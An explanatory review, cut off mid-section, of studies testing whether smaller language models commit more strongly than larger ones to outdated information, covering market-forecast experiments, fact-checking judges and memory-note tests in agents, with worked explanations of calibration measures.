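# Whether smaller language models are more overconfident than larger ones when acting on outdated information

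## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using numbers called parameters that are set during training on a very large body of writing. Developers tend to release models in several sizes. Models with more parameters usually score better on tests but are slower and cost more to run. Developers now use both large and small models in agents, which are systems that let a model take actions such as booking a room or querying a database, as well as write replies.

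Agents often work from old information. A note in an assistant's memory may give last month's meeting room, and a model's knowledge stops at roughly the date when its developer stopped collecting training text. The claim is that smaller, faster models commit more strongly than larger ones to judgements based on such information. It has some intuitive appeal, since small models do worse on most things. Researchers use each of the terms "small", "outdated", "acting" and "overconfident" in more than one sense, and results that seem to conflict sometimes come from studies of different questions.

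### What counts as small, and why fast is something else

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich, Diao and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and replies quickly enough there to serve one user's agent. Most models below 10 billion parameters met that definition in 2025. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) uses much the same definition and keeps the 10 billion mark for 2026. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) uses a looser range of 1 to 12 billion, with some models near 20 billion.

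In many experiments, "small" and "larger" only describe models relative to the others tested. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026), a study of outdated memory notes, compared models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and called the last two "larger", though all four are small by the consumer-device test. Its findings about "larger" models may not carry over to a choice between an 8-billion-parameter model and a frontier one.

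Parameter count can be an ambiguous measure of a model's size. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a flagship model with 235 billion parameters, of which only 22 billion are active for any one token. Some developers publish no parameter counts, so their models can be ordered only by product tier, such as Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

A model's speed doesn't depend only on its size. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes that model as "smaller and faster" than its Opus and Sonnet contemporaries. But every Qwen3 model can run in a thinking mode, where it writes out its working before answering, or in a non-thinking mode that skips this step. A large model that skips the reasoning step can therefore reply sooner than a small one that reasons at length. Developers can also speed up a model without altering it. Anthropic's *Fast mode* raises output speed by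 up to 2.5 times on the same model, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". Anthropic offers this paid option on its larger Opus and Fable models but not on Sonnet or Haiku.

This distinction matters because size and reasoning need not push behaviour in the same direction. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models decline questions that have no reliable answer. Going from 8 to 405 billion parameters within the Llama family made almost no difference, but two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figure is dated. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which longer reasoning made models more overconfident. Comparing a small model in quick mode with a large model in thinking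 mode therefore cannot show which of the two differences mattered.

### What counts as outdated

Stale information was correct when someone recorded it, and newer facts have since replaced it. It reaches a model by two routes.

A model's information can become outdated because its parameters stop changing after training while the world continues to change. Asked who currently holds an office, the model may give an answer that was right a year ago. Kirichenko and colleagues use the category "Stale" for questions about events after a model's training, where the answers in the training text may be out of date. The question may not hint at this, so the model has to infer from the date, or from the kind of fact involved, that its knowledge may be too old.

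The other route is the prompt, which is all the text a model receives before it responds. Old values in the prompt can come from a stored memory, a tool's cached result, or another agent. In Hu and Ramachandran's memory study, for example, a stored note puts a meeting in Room A, while the calendar, also in the prompt, puts it in Room B. Their companion paper, *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026), studies agents that hand a task to a helper along with their working notes, including conclusions the agents have since withdrawn. On this route, the prompt may also contain evidence that a value is outdated, such as a timestamp or a newer record, and the model has to compare the two. A model could be good at this and poor at doubting what it learned in training, or the reverse, so a result for one route is weak evidence about the other.

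It also matters whether current data would answer the question. Anyone can look up the current meeting room, but an unknowable question is about a future outcome that no available evidence can settle in advance, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, showed models market figures from the wrong date and asked questions of this kind. Current figures would not have settled those questions either. It is sensible to check a stale record, but checking doesn't help with an unknowable question, so the sensible response is to decline.

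### What counts as acting

Commitment means choosing to answer or act when declining or checking is also on offer. In Aggarwal's prompts a client asks an analyst's assistant for a directional call, a judgement that something will go up or down, or will or will not happen. The model can give its best probability, search the web, or tell the client that the outcome is unpredictable. The measure is then a simple share:

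commitment = cases in which the model answers or acts ÷ all cases

The measured rate of commitment depends on the threshold. When the prompt held a full panel of market figures, Aggarwal found a rate of 54.0% across twelve models if any call counted as a commitment, even a hesitant 52%. The rate fell to 7.5% when he counted only answers at least 15 points away from 50%. Whether the models were "committing strongly" depends on how their answers are used, since a client who trades on any call would act on 54.0% of them.

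Other experiments, including the memory and delegation studies, make the model choose from a fixed list of actions that doesn't include declining to act. They can show which value a model acts on, but not whether it would have declined if given the option.

### The measures

Overconfidence in its usual technical sense compares stated confidence, the probability that a model gives for its own answer or forecast being right, with how often it is right:

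overconfidence gap = average stated confidence − share of answers that are right

Suvarna and colleagues asked the model for this number before it began the task, using only the task description. Much other work asks for it after the model has answered. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that models were overconfident when predicting which tasks they could solve and remained overconfident as they worked through tasks with several steps.

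A model can have a large gap between its stated confidence and its success rate without being unusually confident. On one command-line task in *Blind Spots*, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B had a stated confidence of 88% and solved the task in none of 32 attempts. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, had the same stated confidence and succeeded in 26 of 32. Their gaps were 88 points and about 7 points, and the whole difference came from ability. Small models fail more often, so they will show larger gaps than large ones unless their stated confidence is correspondingly lower.

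The Brier score judges each forecast separately. Write p for the stated probability that something happens, and o for the outcome, 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.250, because each forecast is off by one half whatever the outcome. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it does not, so confident errors raise the score sharply. A model that always gives 50% and is right half the time has a gap of zero even though its forecasts are useless, a problem that its score of 0.250 reveals.

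Neither measure has anything to do with staleness as such. For that, the memory and delegation studies use two others. The simpler one counts how often the old value wins:

stale-value reliance = cases in which the action follows the outdated value ÷ all cases

This needs to be compared with chance, because a model that picks at random among three options will choose the outdated one a third of the time, even though it isn't relying on outdated information.

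The other measure asks what the old information cost:

net change in accuracy = accuracy with the stale information − accuracy without it

A negative value means net harm. Accuracy cannot drop below zero, so the harm can never exceed the accuracy the model started with. Hu and Ramachandran designed their memory study around this limit. In one half of the study, only the stored note can supply the answer ("book my usual airline"), so a model without the note guesses among three options and is right about a third of the time. Always following a stale note then lowers accuracy by about 33 points. In the other half, the prompt also contains the current record, so accuracy without the note is close to 100%, and the same behaviour lowers it by about 100 points.

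This complicates comparisons of size, because a more capable model often has more accuracy to lose. In the delegation study, when the prompt contained 32 copies of a withdrawn conclusion, models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters followed it at fairly similar rates, 45% and 51%. Yet the smaller model's net change was about zero, while the larger model had a net loss of 19 points. Part of the reason is that the prompts also contained a useful, correct note, whose benefit offset the damage in the smaller model. The net figure alone would make the smaller model look safe, even though it acted on withdrawn conclusions nearly half the time.

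Youden's J, a statistic that Aggarwal borrowed from diagnostic testing, deals with models that decline too readily:

J = decline rate on unknowable questions − decline rate on answerable questions

His answerable questions used the same kind of market panel but asked about something visible on it, such as whether an indicator stood above 42.6. A model that declines every question or answers every question scores 0, and a perfect score is 1, or 100 in Aggarwal's units. The statistic's reliability depends on the answerable questions, which serve as controls. In three of his question sets, every unknowable item contained the word "will" and no answerable item did, so a model that simply declined whenever that word appeared would have scored 100. Aggarwal acknowledges this and treats it as the main unresolved threat to his results.

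### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, two models, S (small) and L (large), are each given 100 cases with stale data and may decline any of them. Each model gives the same confidence every time it commits, which keeps the Brier scores simple.

| | Model S | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 80 times | 40 times |
| Stated confidence when it commits | 70% | 90% |
| Right when it commits | 50% | 60% |
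| Overconfidence gap | 20 points | 30 points |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.330 |
| Right actions | 40 | 24 |
| Wrong actions | 40 | 16 |

L is more overconfident than S by the usual definition and has a worse Brier score, but S takes 40 wrong actions and L takes only 16. L is therefore the bigger concern for someone who reads the stated probabilities, while S is usually the bigger concern for someone whose system carries out whatever the model decides. If a wrong action loses as much as a right one gains, S breaks even and L comes out 8 ahead. S does better only when a wrong action loses less than two-thirds of what a right one gains.

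The gap covers only the cases that each model chose to answer. Suppose that both models, if pressed on the cases they declined, would have given 50% confidence and been right half the time. Over all 100 cases, the gap would then be 16 points for S and 12 for L, which reverses the ranking. So the answer to the title question can depend on which measure a study reports and which cases it counts.

### What a decisive test needs

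The models should come from one family, so that size is the main thing that varies. Qwen3 is convenient because it has six models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, that use all their parameters for every token, and a thinking mode that an experimenter can keep on or off throughout. Comparing these models still would not isolate the effect of size, because the Qwen Team trained the smaller ones partly on the outputs of the larger ones. Hu and Ramachandran describe size in their Qwen3 comparison as "an observational index" over models that also differ in data and tuning.

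A test should present the same fact in versions a day, a month and a year old, with a current version as a control. Without the control, a model that treats all data as unreliable would score well. The model should also have a current source in the prompt or a tool for finding one, since otherwise acting on the old value may be its best guess.

The model needs a real option to decline, and that option must be worded carefully. In pilot runs, Aggarwal found that an explicit "unknowable" option suppressed the behaviour he wanted to measure, because it gave the model a safe answer. The experimenter also has to record the model's stated confidence and action on every case, including those it declines.

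As of October 2026, no known study does all of this. The memory study uses one model family, varied dates and a current record, but it scores only which action the model picks from a fixed list. Aggarwal's market study records confidence and action and lets the model decline, but it compares models from several developers on questions that more recent data could not answer. Until a study combines the two designs, the claim remains a hypothesis with indirect evidence for and against it.

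## Directional market calls made from figures of the wrong date

The closest known test of directional calls made from old data is Aggarwal's market study, a single-author preprint whose second version dates from August 2026. Aggarwal had found that models usually decline to predict a price when given only the question, but often predict one when the prompt also contains a table of market figures. The figures might give the model useful information, or a professional-looking table might be enough, whatever numbers it contains. To tell these explanations apart, he filled some of the tables with figures from the wrong date. He wasn't trying to test staleness or model size, but twelve models saw the same tables, so the results also allow a comparison between larger and smaller models from the same developer.

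### The prompt and the four panels

Each prompt gives today's date, assigns the model the role of an analyst's assistant and describes a web search tool that returns information only up to that date. The client's question follows the panel of figures, such as whether Bitcoin will close higher in 30 days than it did today. The model then answers with a probability, searches or declines. Aggarwal treats declining as the right action because the direction of a heavily traded asset over a few weeks is close to a coin flip. He counts a search as a mistake because it can't find next month's price, but he doesn't count it as a commitment.

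The wrong-date experiment used 24 events, each pairing an asset with a date, and four versions of the panel for each event. The panels included technical indicators, such as moving averages, which traders calculate from past prices and trading volumes.

| Panel | Contents | Commitment across 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | Current and recent prices, two indicators | 24.5% |
| Full, real | The same, plus four more indicators and a label for the state of the market | 37.6% |
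| Full, old indicators | Real prices and label, but all six indicators from an earlier date for the same asset | 38.3% |
| Fully replaced | Every figure and the label from a different date; only the asset's name is true | 36.8% |

Only the panel with old indicators is strictly stale, because Aggarwal took those values from earlier dates. He says only that the fully replaced panel comes from "a different date", which could be later. He also removed anything that could reveal the swap. The old indicators come from dates when the price had moved in the same direction, and the numbers on the fully replaced panel are consistent with one another.

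### Commitment across all twelve models

Replacing current indicators with old ones barely changed how often models committed to a directional call. They committed 0.7 points more often with the old indicators, with a 90% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fits the data) from −2.1 to +3.1 points. When the whole panel of indicators was replaced, the difference was −0.8 points, with an interval from −4.5 to +2.7. Aggarwal calls these rates equivalent because both intervals lie within 5 points of zero. He chose that margin after seeing the first estimate, so the intervals are a better guide than the claim of equivalence. In four other runs, some with fewer models, the differences were −0.2, −1.1, −0.6 and +2.6 points.

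The models treated old figures like current ones, but they had no way to tell them apart, since nothing on the panel was recognisably out of date. Even a model that rejects every figure it recognises as out of date would have done the same. The experiment therefore shows what happens when models don't notice stale data, but it doesn't measure how well models of different sizes notice it.

Models did commit more often when the panel had more figures. In a separate run with 16 cryptocurrency events and seven models, the commitment rate was 0.0% with no indicators, 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven. The 24.5% in the table above is for the thin panel, which Aggarwal sometimes calls "no panel". That panel contains prices and two indicators, so 24.5% isn't the rate at which models commit without any data.

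The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemma committed in 88% to 100% of cases whichever panel they saw, and these three account for nearly all of the 24.5%. Four models never committed. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B never committed with the thin panel and did so in 4% to 17% of cases with a fuller one. The remaining three models, all Anthropic's, account for roughly three-quarters of the rise from the thin panel to the full one, so the experiment's evidence about the effect of a panel comes mostly from one developer's models.

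Qwen3.7-plus, one of the four models that never committed, may not have been cautious. Aggarwal's software could not read 75.0% of its replies, and he counted unreadable replies as non-commitments. Leaving this model out raises all four averages by two to four points and doesn't change the pattern. The scoring rule could still distort a comparison by size, because a weak model that often breaks the reply format would look cautious.

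### Haiku, Sonnet and Opus

Anthropic's three models can be ordered only by product tier, from Haiku (the smallest) to Sonnet to Opus. The last column of the table below comes from a different experiment, which used 24 questions each on cryptocurrency prices, upcoming sports fixtures and whether it would rain ten days later.

| Model | Thin panel | Full, real | Full, old indicators | Three-domain set |
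|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 45.8% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 86.1% |

The fourth column peaks at Sonnet, whereas it should fall from Haiku to Opus if smaller models commit more readily to stale data. Haiku committed on 12 events and Opus on 8, but chance could easily produce a gap of four events out of 24.

Comparing each model with itself is more useful, since a model that commits often with any data will also commit often with old data. Switching from current to old indicators added one call for Haiku, two for Sonnet and five for Opus. The largest model changed most, which is the opposite of what we would expect if smaller models were more overconfident. Together, the three models committed 11.1 points more often with the old indicators (interval 4.2 to 18.1). But when every figure on the panel was from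 another date, their joint rate was 40.3%, the same as with real data. This second comparison is imprecise (interval −11.1 to +11.1 points), so Aggarwal leaves open whether the extra calls come only with partly replaced panels or with false panels in general. The extra calls are no evidence that small models are worse with old data, and only weak evidence for the opposite.

The three-domain set reverses the order of Haiku and Opus. Haiku committed on none of the 72 unpredictable questions, Sonnet on 51 and Opus on 62. Haiku declined two-thirds of these questions and searched on the rest, but it correctly answered every control question about the figures on the panel. The panels in this set held the right figures for their dates, so none of these results involved stale data. They show how much a model's willingness to commit depends on the questions.

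Some of Opus's 62 commitments may have been reasonable. The weather panels included a rain probability from a set of forecasting models, and such forecasts have some skill ten days ahead. An answer near 24% may be reasonable when the panel gives 24%, but Aggarwal's scoring counts it as an error. He calls weather the weakest of his domains for this reason. Without the weather questions, Opus still committed on at least 38 of the remaining 48 and Sonnet on at least 27, while Haiku committed on none. The order of Sonnet and Opus might change, but Haiku would still have the fewest commitments.

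Aggarwal attributes the reversal to the different sets of cases. The amount of data on the panel may explain Haiku's part in it, because the three-domain panels were the size of the thin panel, with which Haiku had never committed either. It can't explain Opus's part. With a thin panel in the first experiment, Opus committed on none of 24 questions. To reach 62 in the three-domain set, it must have committed on at least 14 of the 24 cryptocurrency questions, even if it committed on all 48 sports and weather questions. The reply format is another possible cause, since by Aggarwal's description the equity prompt left room for one sentence of reasoning and the three-domain prompt asked only for a decision and a probability. A change in the questions or the format moved Opus from never committing to committing more often than not. That shift is bigger than the gap between any two Anthropic tiers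 on the old indicators, so neither experiment can establish an order by size.

The other developers' models provide little evidence about the effect of size. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both committed on 100% of the three-domain questions. Aggarwal takes this as a sign that size makes no difference, but a difference can't be detected if both models are already at the maximum. Of the two open models with parameter counts in their names, the smaller, Gemma 4 31B, committed on 23.6% of the questions and the larger, Llama 3.3 70B, on 6.9%. However, they come from different developers, and 23.6% of Llama's replies were unreadable and counted as non-commitments.

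Product tier isn't a clean measure of size. Anthropic's three models come from different releases (4.5, 5 and 4.8), so their training may differ in many ways besides scale. Aggarwal's data support the claim that scale didn't produce a consistent order among these twelve models. That is weaker than his own conclusion about the spread between models, "Whatever governs this is not scale."

### How confident the calls were

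Aggarwal measured forecast quality in a separate run on stocks, with 40 cases and the same number of models. He asked whether a share would close higher in ten trading days and balanced the cases so that half of the shares rose. Models committed to a direction in 6.5% of cases when given only the question, 14.8% when given two current prices, and 54.0% when given a full panel of current figures.

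A fourth version of the prompt contained another company's panel, with the dates changed to match the case. Commitment fell to 3.5%, below the rate for the bare question. So models can refuse to act on data that is visibly wrong. None of Aggarwal's panels had an old date printed on it. An accurate panel with such a date would test whether models also refuse to act on data that is visibly old, and whether larger models do so more reliably.

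The models' stated probabilities changed much less than their actions. Between the bare question and the full panel, the average distance from 50% grew from 4.7 to 7.7 points, while commitment grew by 48 points. This comparison is imperfect because the prompt asked for a probability only if the model chose to answer. The average is therefore probably based on about 31 calls for the bare question and about 260 for the full panel, and the models that answered the bare question may not be typical of those that answered with a panel.

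Only about one call in seven was firm, since the rate with the full panel drops from 54.0% to 7.5% under the stricter 15-point threshold. The word "strongly" in the claim about small models therefore doesn't describe most of the calls Aggarwal observed, from models of any tier.

Even so, the calls did worse than hesitation would have. Their Brier score was 0.281, against 0.250 for always saying 50%. A rough calculation shows where the extra error came from. If every call lies a distance d from one half and a share a of the calls have the right direction, then:

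Brier score = 0.25 + d² − d(2a − 1)

The average distance was 0.077, and 35.6% of the calls that favoured a direction were right. These values give a score of about 0.278, close to the actual score. If half of the calls had been right, the score would have been about 0.256. Most of the excess error therefore comes from calls that pointed the wrong way, and only a little from their confidence.

The models stated about 58% confidence in the direction they favoured and were right about 36% of the time, an overconfidence gap of roughly 22 points. This may partly reflect the period Aggarwal tested, because the models tended to expect recent price movements to continue, a pattern that had no predictive value in those weeks. The models also agreed with one another on the same case 90% of the time, so the 257 scored calls are far from independent. Aggarwal's interval accounts for this and still puts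 the score between 0.008 and 0.056 above 0.250, but it doesn't show how the same habit would do in a period when trends continued.

The score pools all twelve models and is based on current figures, so it doesn't show whether Haiku's forecasts were more overconfident than Opus's, or whether older figures would have made either model's forecasts worse.

### Model judges and mixed evidence

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) also tests directional commitment, but in fact-checking rather than markets. Models act as judges that read a claim and a set of evidence, then return one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting or not enough evidence. Xu focused on claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, because a judge that returns "supported" or "refuted" on one of these has picked a side.

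Four current models judged 150 claims with conflicting evidence from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence selected by human annotators. They picked a side in 21.3% to 48.0% of cases, even though the prompt described the conflicting verdict in detail, gave three examples of it and included an instruction not to reduce a conflict to one side. With a neutral prompt that only named the four verdicts, the rates rose to between 59.3% and 64.4%. An earlier panel of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini judged the claim that face masks cause hypoxia "refuted", with an average confidence of 96%. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but added a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear tight-fitting masks for long periods.

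Xu's second set of claims is closer to the problem of stale information. It joins Wikipedia passages from before and after an edit, so some of the conflicts probably arise because a fact changed. The same four models picked a side in 24.0% to 38.0% of the conflicting cases. These rates don't measure reliance on stale values, because Xu counts siding with either passage as an error, even though siding with the newer one may be correct where a fact has changed.

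The order of the models changed between the two sets, much as it did in Aggarwal's experiments. The open model gpt-oss-120b picked a side most often on AVeriTeC and least often on the Wikipedia set. Mistral Small 4 went from the lowest rate to the second highest. It also had the lowest accuracy of the four on claims with one-sided evidence, so its low rate on AVeriTeC wasn't a sign of better judgement overall. Xu didn't design the study to compare model sizes, and four models from three developers are too few to do so.

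In a fresh conversation, Xu asked the judges whether the evidence on each claim conflicted. Two of the four gave usable results, and they recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims on which they had picked a side. Aggarwal's models likewise usually called a question unpredictable when he had them assess that first. In both studies, then, models often committed to an answer for reasons other than failing to understand the situation, so if smaller models do commit more, weaker understanding need not be the reason. The Wikipedia and AVeriTeC rates both depend on the datasets' own labels, and Xu started but did not finish an independent check of them.

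### Trading and forecasting studies

As of October 2026, the claim about size has no known original source, and no known trading or forecasting study varies both model size and the age of the data while measuring confidence. There is better evidence that outdated information causes problems for trading agents in general. The essay *Can AI Reason About Politics?* reports that its author's agent, which trades on political prediction markets, repeatedly confused current with outdated information and settled events with pending ones. Telling the agent the current date and reminding it to use current information fixed most of these mistakes. Aggarwal's prompts already included the date, which may have prevented some errors that a deployed agent would make.

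*LiveTradeBench* (2025) puts a cost on delay. It takes an agent's trading decisions and carries them out k days late, then compares the cumulative return with that of the same decisions on time:

change in return = return with a delay of k days − return with no delay

In *LiveTradeBench*, carrying out the agents' decisions after a delay systematically lowered returns. In Aggarwal's setting, by contrast, current figures had no predictive value, so old ones couldn't do worse. But the *LiveTradeBench* agents used current data and did not choose the delay, so the lower returns show that their decisions became outdated but don't show that the agents were too confident in them.

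In very fast markets, a larger model may itself make the data stale. If it takes longer to reply, the prices it read are older by the time its order arrives. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) tested the trade-off between answer quality and speed in a simulation of high-frequency trading and found that giving up some quality for speed can improve trading yield. Trading yield doesn't show which models were overconfident, but the result suggests that a comparison by size should keep the age of the data the same when the models act, not only when they read it.

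A model can also read fresh news that is already useless for trading. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) tested fast decision models, which return probabilities for fixed questions and write no text, on company news published before the US stock market opened. The forecasts of three commercial models correlated weakly with the overnight price move up to the opening, at 0.074 to 0.077. Their correlation with the move after the opening, the part a trader could still profit from, was about zero, as the market had already absorbed the news. The commercial models' stated probabilities also overstated their accuracy, but the study did not include a larger, slower version of the same models for comparison.

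More reasoning doesn't reliably fix overconfidence in forecasts either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from a prediction market and found every model overconfident. GPT-5.2 in its highest reasoning setting was the worst calibrated, though it produced about 26 times as much text as Claude Opus 4.5, which was the best calibrated. Both are older models, and they differ in much more than reasoning time.

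*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) comes closest to testing the effect of data age across models of different sizes. It asked models about daily news events from before and after their training data ended. For GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the decline in accuracy sped up soon after that point. The much smaller Llama-3-8B was already losing accuracy slowly in the months before its own cutoff. These models are now at least two years old, and the results don't show whether their confidence fell along with their accuracy, so they can't establish whether the smaller model was more overconfident.

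*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) compares market forecasts from models of different sizes, but gives them all data of the same age. Base models with 8 and 30 billion parameters predicted a gain on 76% and 72% of tasks. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3, did so on 69% to 70%, while prices actually rose on 51%. The smaller models were therefore slightly more biased towards predicting gains, but they also predicted much smaller movements. The median ratio of the predicted move to the actual one was 0.14 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.18 for the 30-billion one, against 0.37 to 0.44 for the stronger three. Whether the smaller models committed more strongly thus depends on whether a trader acts on the predicted direction or the predicted size of the move.

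## Following an outdated memory note when a current record is available

In Aggarwal's market study, the models had no way to tell old figures from current ones. Hu and Ramachandran's memory study includes prompts that show the old value alongside its replacement, so the models can tell them apart. All four models belong to the Qwen3 family. That makes the study a more direct test of the claim about size, at least among small models.

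### The room-booking test

In each scenario the model picks one of three actions. Hu and Ramachandran tested prompts with no stored note, a correct one, an outdated one, or both. In the room-booking scenario, the right choice is always Room B, which is listed in the calendar, and the outdated note gives Room A.

The researchers wrote 300 scenarios. Half provide both a memory note and a current calendar (the "Safety" suite), and half provide only the note (the "Benefit" suite). They ran all four models with thinking mode off. They also ran each scenario with the options in three different orders, so that a tendency to pick the first option wouldn't be mistaken for reliance on the note.

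The table gives each model's stale-value reliance.

| What the prompt contains | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old note only | 92% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Old and correct values both stored, no calendar | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain old note and a current record | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Old note that looks most current, and a current record | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

The top row shows slightly more reliance on the note in larger models, but this has little to do with overconfidence. Nothing in those prompts contradicts the note, and the models couldn't decline or check. They followed correct notes at almost the same rates (94%, 99%, 100% and 100%), so the row mostly measures how reliably a model uses a note at all. Turning on thinking mode raised the 0.6B model's reliance from 92% to 99% and left the 8B model at 100%. Hu and Ramachandran take this as evidence that thinking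 doesn't fix the problem, but they tested thinking mode only in the memory-only suite, where a model that reasons well would also follow the note because it has no other information.

Acting on a single old note can be sensible or reckless depending on the stakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of a shipping address stored sixty days ago. An agent can reasonably send routine printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable, and decline if it can't. If checking isn't possible, the rule for minimising expected loss is simple:

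act if (chance that the note is wrong) × (cost of acting on a wrong note) < cost of declining

An agent with a 10% chance of being wrong should act if a mistake would do less than ten times as much harm as declining. The memory study doesn't specify these harms, so there is no basis for calling the 100% reliance in the top row too high or too low.

The second row supports the claim most clearly. When memory held both the old and the current value, the two smaller models chose the old one half the time, while the two larger ones almost never did. Hu and Ramachandran describe the general failure as over-trust rather than confusion. But a model that ignored the third option and picked between the two stored values at random would choose the old one 50% of the time, and a model strongly committed to the old value would choose it more often.

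A plain, outdated note misled only the 0.6B model when the prompt also contained the current record. That model's accuracy fell by 18 points, while the other three models lost no accuracy. So even this result only sets one very small model apart from the rest and doesn't show steady improvement with size.

### Notes that look newer than they are

Hu and Ramachandran then made the outdated note more convincing in steps, for example by giving it a later date than the current record. Level 0 is the unaltered note from the table above, and level 3 is the most convincing version.

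| Level | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 48% | 43% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 43% | 45% | 83% | 94% |
| 3 | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

The relationship between model size and accuracy reverses between levels 1 and 2. At level 3 the 8B model chose the old value every time, so its accuracy fell from 100% to zero. The 0.6B model still chose correctly in some cases.

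The false date made the note look more recent than the calendar entry, so this result is weak evidence that the larger model is careless about old data. A person who saw a calendar entry for Room B and a note dated the next day for Room A might also conclude that the meeting had moved. The study fairly counts this as an error, because the calendar is the authoritative source, but the error comes from trusting a false date. Such dates could arise in practice if an agent's software rewrites an old note and gives it the date of the rewrite.

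Which model makes fewer mistakes depends on how common these notes are. Suppose that a share f of outdated notes look like level 3 and the rest look like level 0. Then:

errors of the 0.6B model = 19% × (1 − f) + 63% × f

errors of the 8B model = 100% × f

The 8B model does better than the 0.6B model when f is below about 34%, and worse when f is above that. The 1.7B model does at least as well as the 8B model for any value of f, although it does far worse on level 1 notes, which this calculation leaves out. The study doesn't measure how often real memory stores contain false dates, so it can't show which size is safer in use.

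The models also gave no probabilities, so a choice of Room A could reflect near-certainty or a guess.

### Label, date, source and position

The levels change more than one feature of the note, so it is hard to tell which one misled the models. Hu and Ramachandran therefore ran a factorial test, switching four features on and off in every combination to make 16 versions of each scenario in the current-record suite. They calculated each feature's effect, in percentage points, as the average reliance across the eight versions with it minus the average across the eight without it.

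| Change to the outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Notes" label removed | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Dated later than the current record | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placed before the current record | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

The date affected the two larger models most, raising their reliance by an average of 33 points more than that of the two smaller ones (95% confidence interval 31 to 36). The effect didn't grow steadily with size, since the 1.7B model responded least. Removing the label made every model rely more on the old note. The official-sounding source had a small effect that hardly varied with size.

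A follow-up varied how much later the note's false date was than the record's date. Reliance on the note jumped when it was dated one day after the record, then levelled off. Hu and Ramachandran also tested whether the models could read the dates. The larger models could, and models that read the dates more accurately also relied more on the falsely dated note. This suggests that the larger models were using the date and the smaller ones partly missed it, but a comparison of four separately trained models can't establish that as the cause.

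Putting the label back on the note removed the jump. The strongest result against larger models therefore depends partly on a prompt that doesn't identify the old text as a note. But the label can't have cancelled the date effect in every version. The effect for the 8B model averaged 56 points, and it couldn't have exceeded 50 if the date had made no difference in the half of the 16 versions that had the label.

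Position is the only feature whose effect changed direction between models. Placing the old note first made the 0.6B model more likely to follow it and the 4B and 8B models less likely. This fits a result from *ConflictBank* (2024), a large collection of contradictory claims and evidence. According to the summary in *MillStone* (2025), larger models gave more weight to evidence later in the prompt and were more susceptible to conflicting evidence than smaller models from the same family. However, *ConflictBank* covers misinformation and ambiguous words as well as facts that have changed, so it is only indirect evidence about stale information.

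### Other models and other kinds of text

Hu and Ramachandran repeated parts of the study with three Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. When an old note was the only source, these models followed it in 46%, 96% and 100% of cases. Giving the old note a false later date raised reliance on it by 6, 53 and 41 percentage points. The smallest model was again much less affected than the largest, but the 3B model was affected most. The 1B model may have made little use of the prompt, since it often ignored the only available note and about 15% of its replies in one condition were unreadable. Placing the old note first didn't increase reliance in any of them, so the reversal by position may be specific to Qwen3.

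They also tested the Qwen3 models on RGB and MisBench, two existing datasets that supply text with wrong answers. The models followed the wrong text in 81% to 94% of cases, and the rate did not clearly rise or fall with model size. On RGB, it was 81% for the 0.6B model, 91% for the 4B model and 83% for the 8B model. Larger models did lose more accuracy. The 8B model lost 32 points and the 0.6B model lost none, because the 8B model could answer 41% of the questions unaided and the 0.6B model only 4%. MisBench consists of misinformation that was never correct, so its results concern misplaced trust in general more than outdated information.

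In a final check, the same wrong value appeared as a memory, a document or an earlier message. The 0.6B model followed it in 31% of cases when it was a memory, 62% when it was a document and 22% when it was an earlier message. The 8B model followed it in at most 3% of cases for any of the three. Very small models were thus more likely to follow outdated text of any kind when nothing made it look current, and they didn't follow memory notes especially often.

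### What true dates do

The memory study used false dates, so it doesn't show how models handle accurate ones. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with real facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. Two models answered 468 questions about current facts, once with the outdated statements removed from the list they were given and once with them left in. The top statement was the same both times and was almost always the current one.

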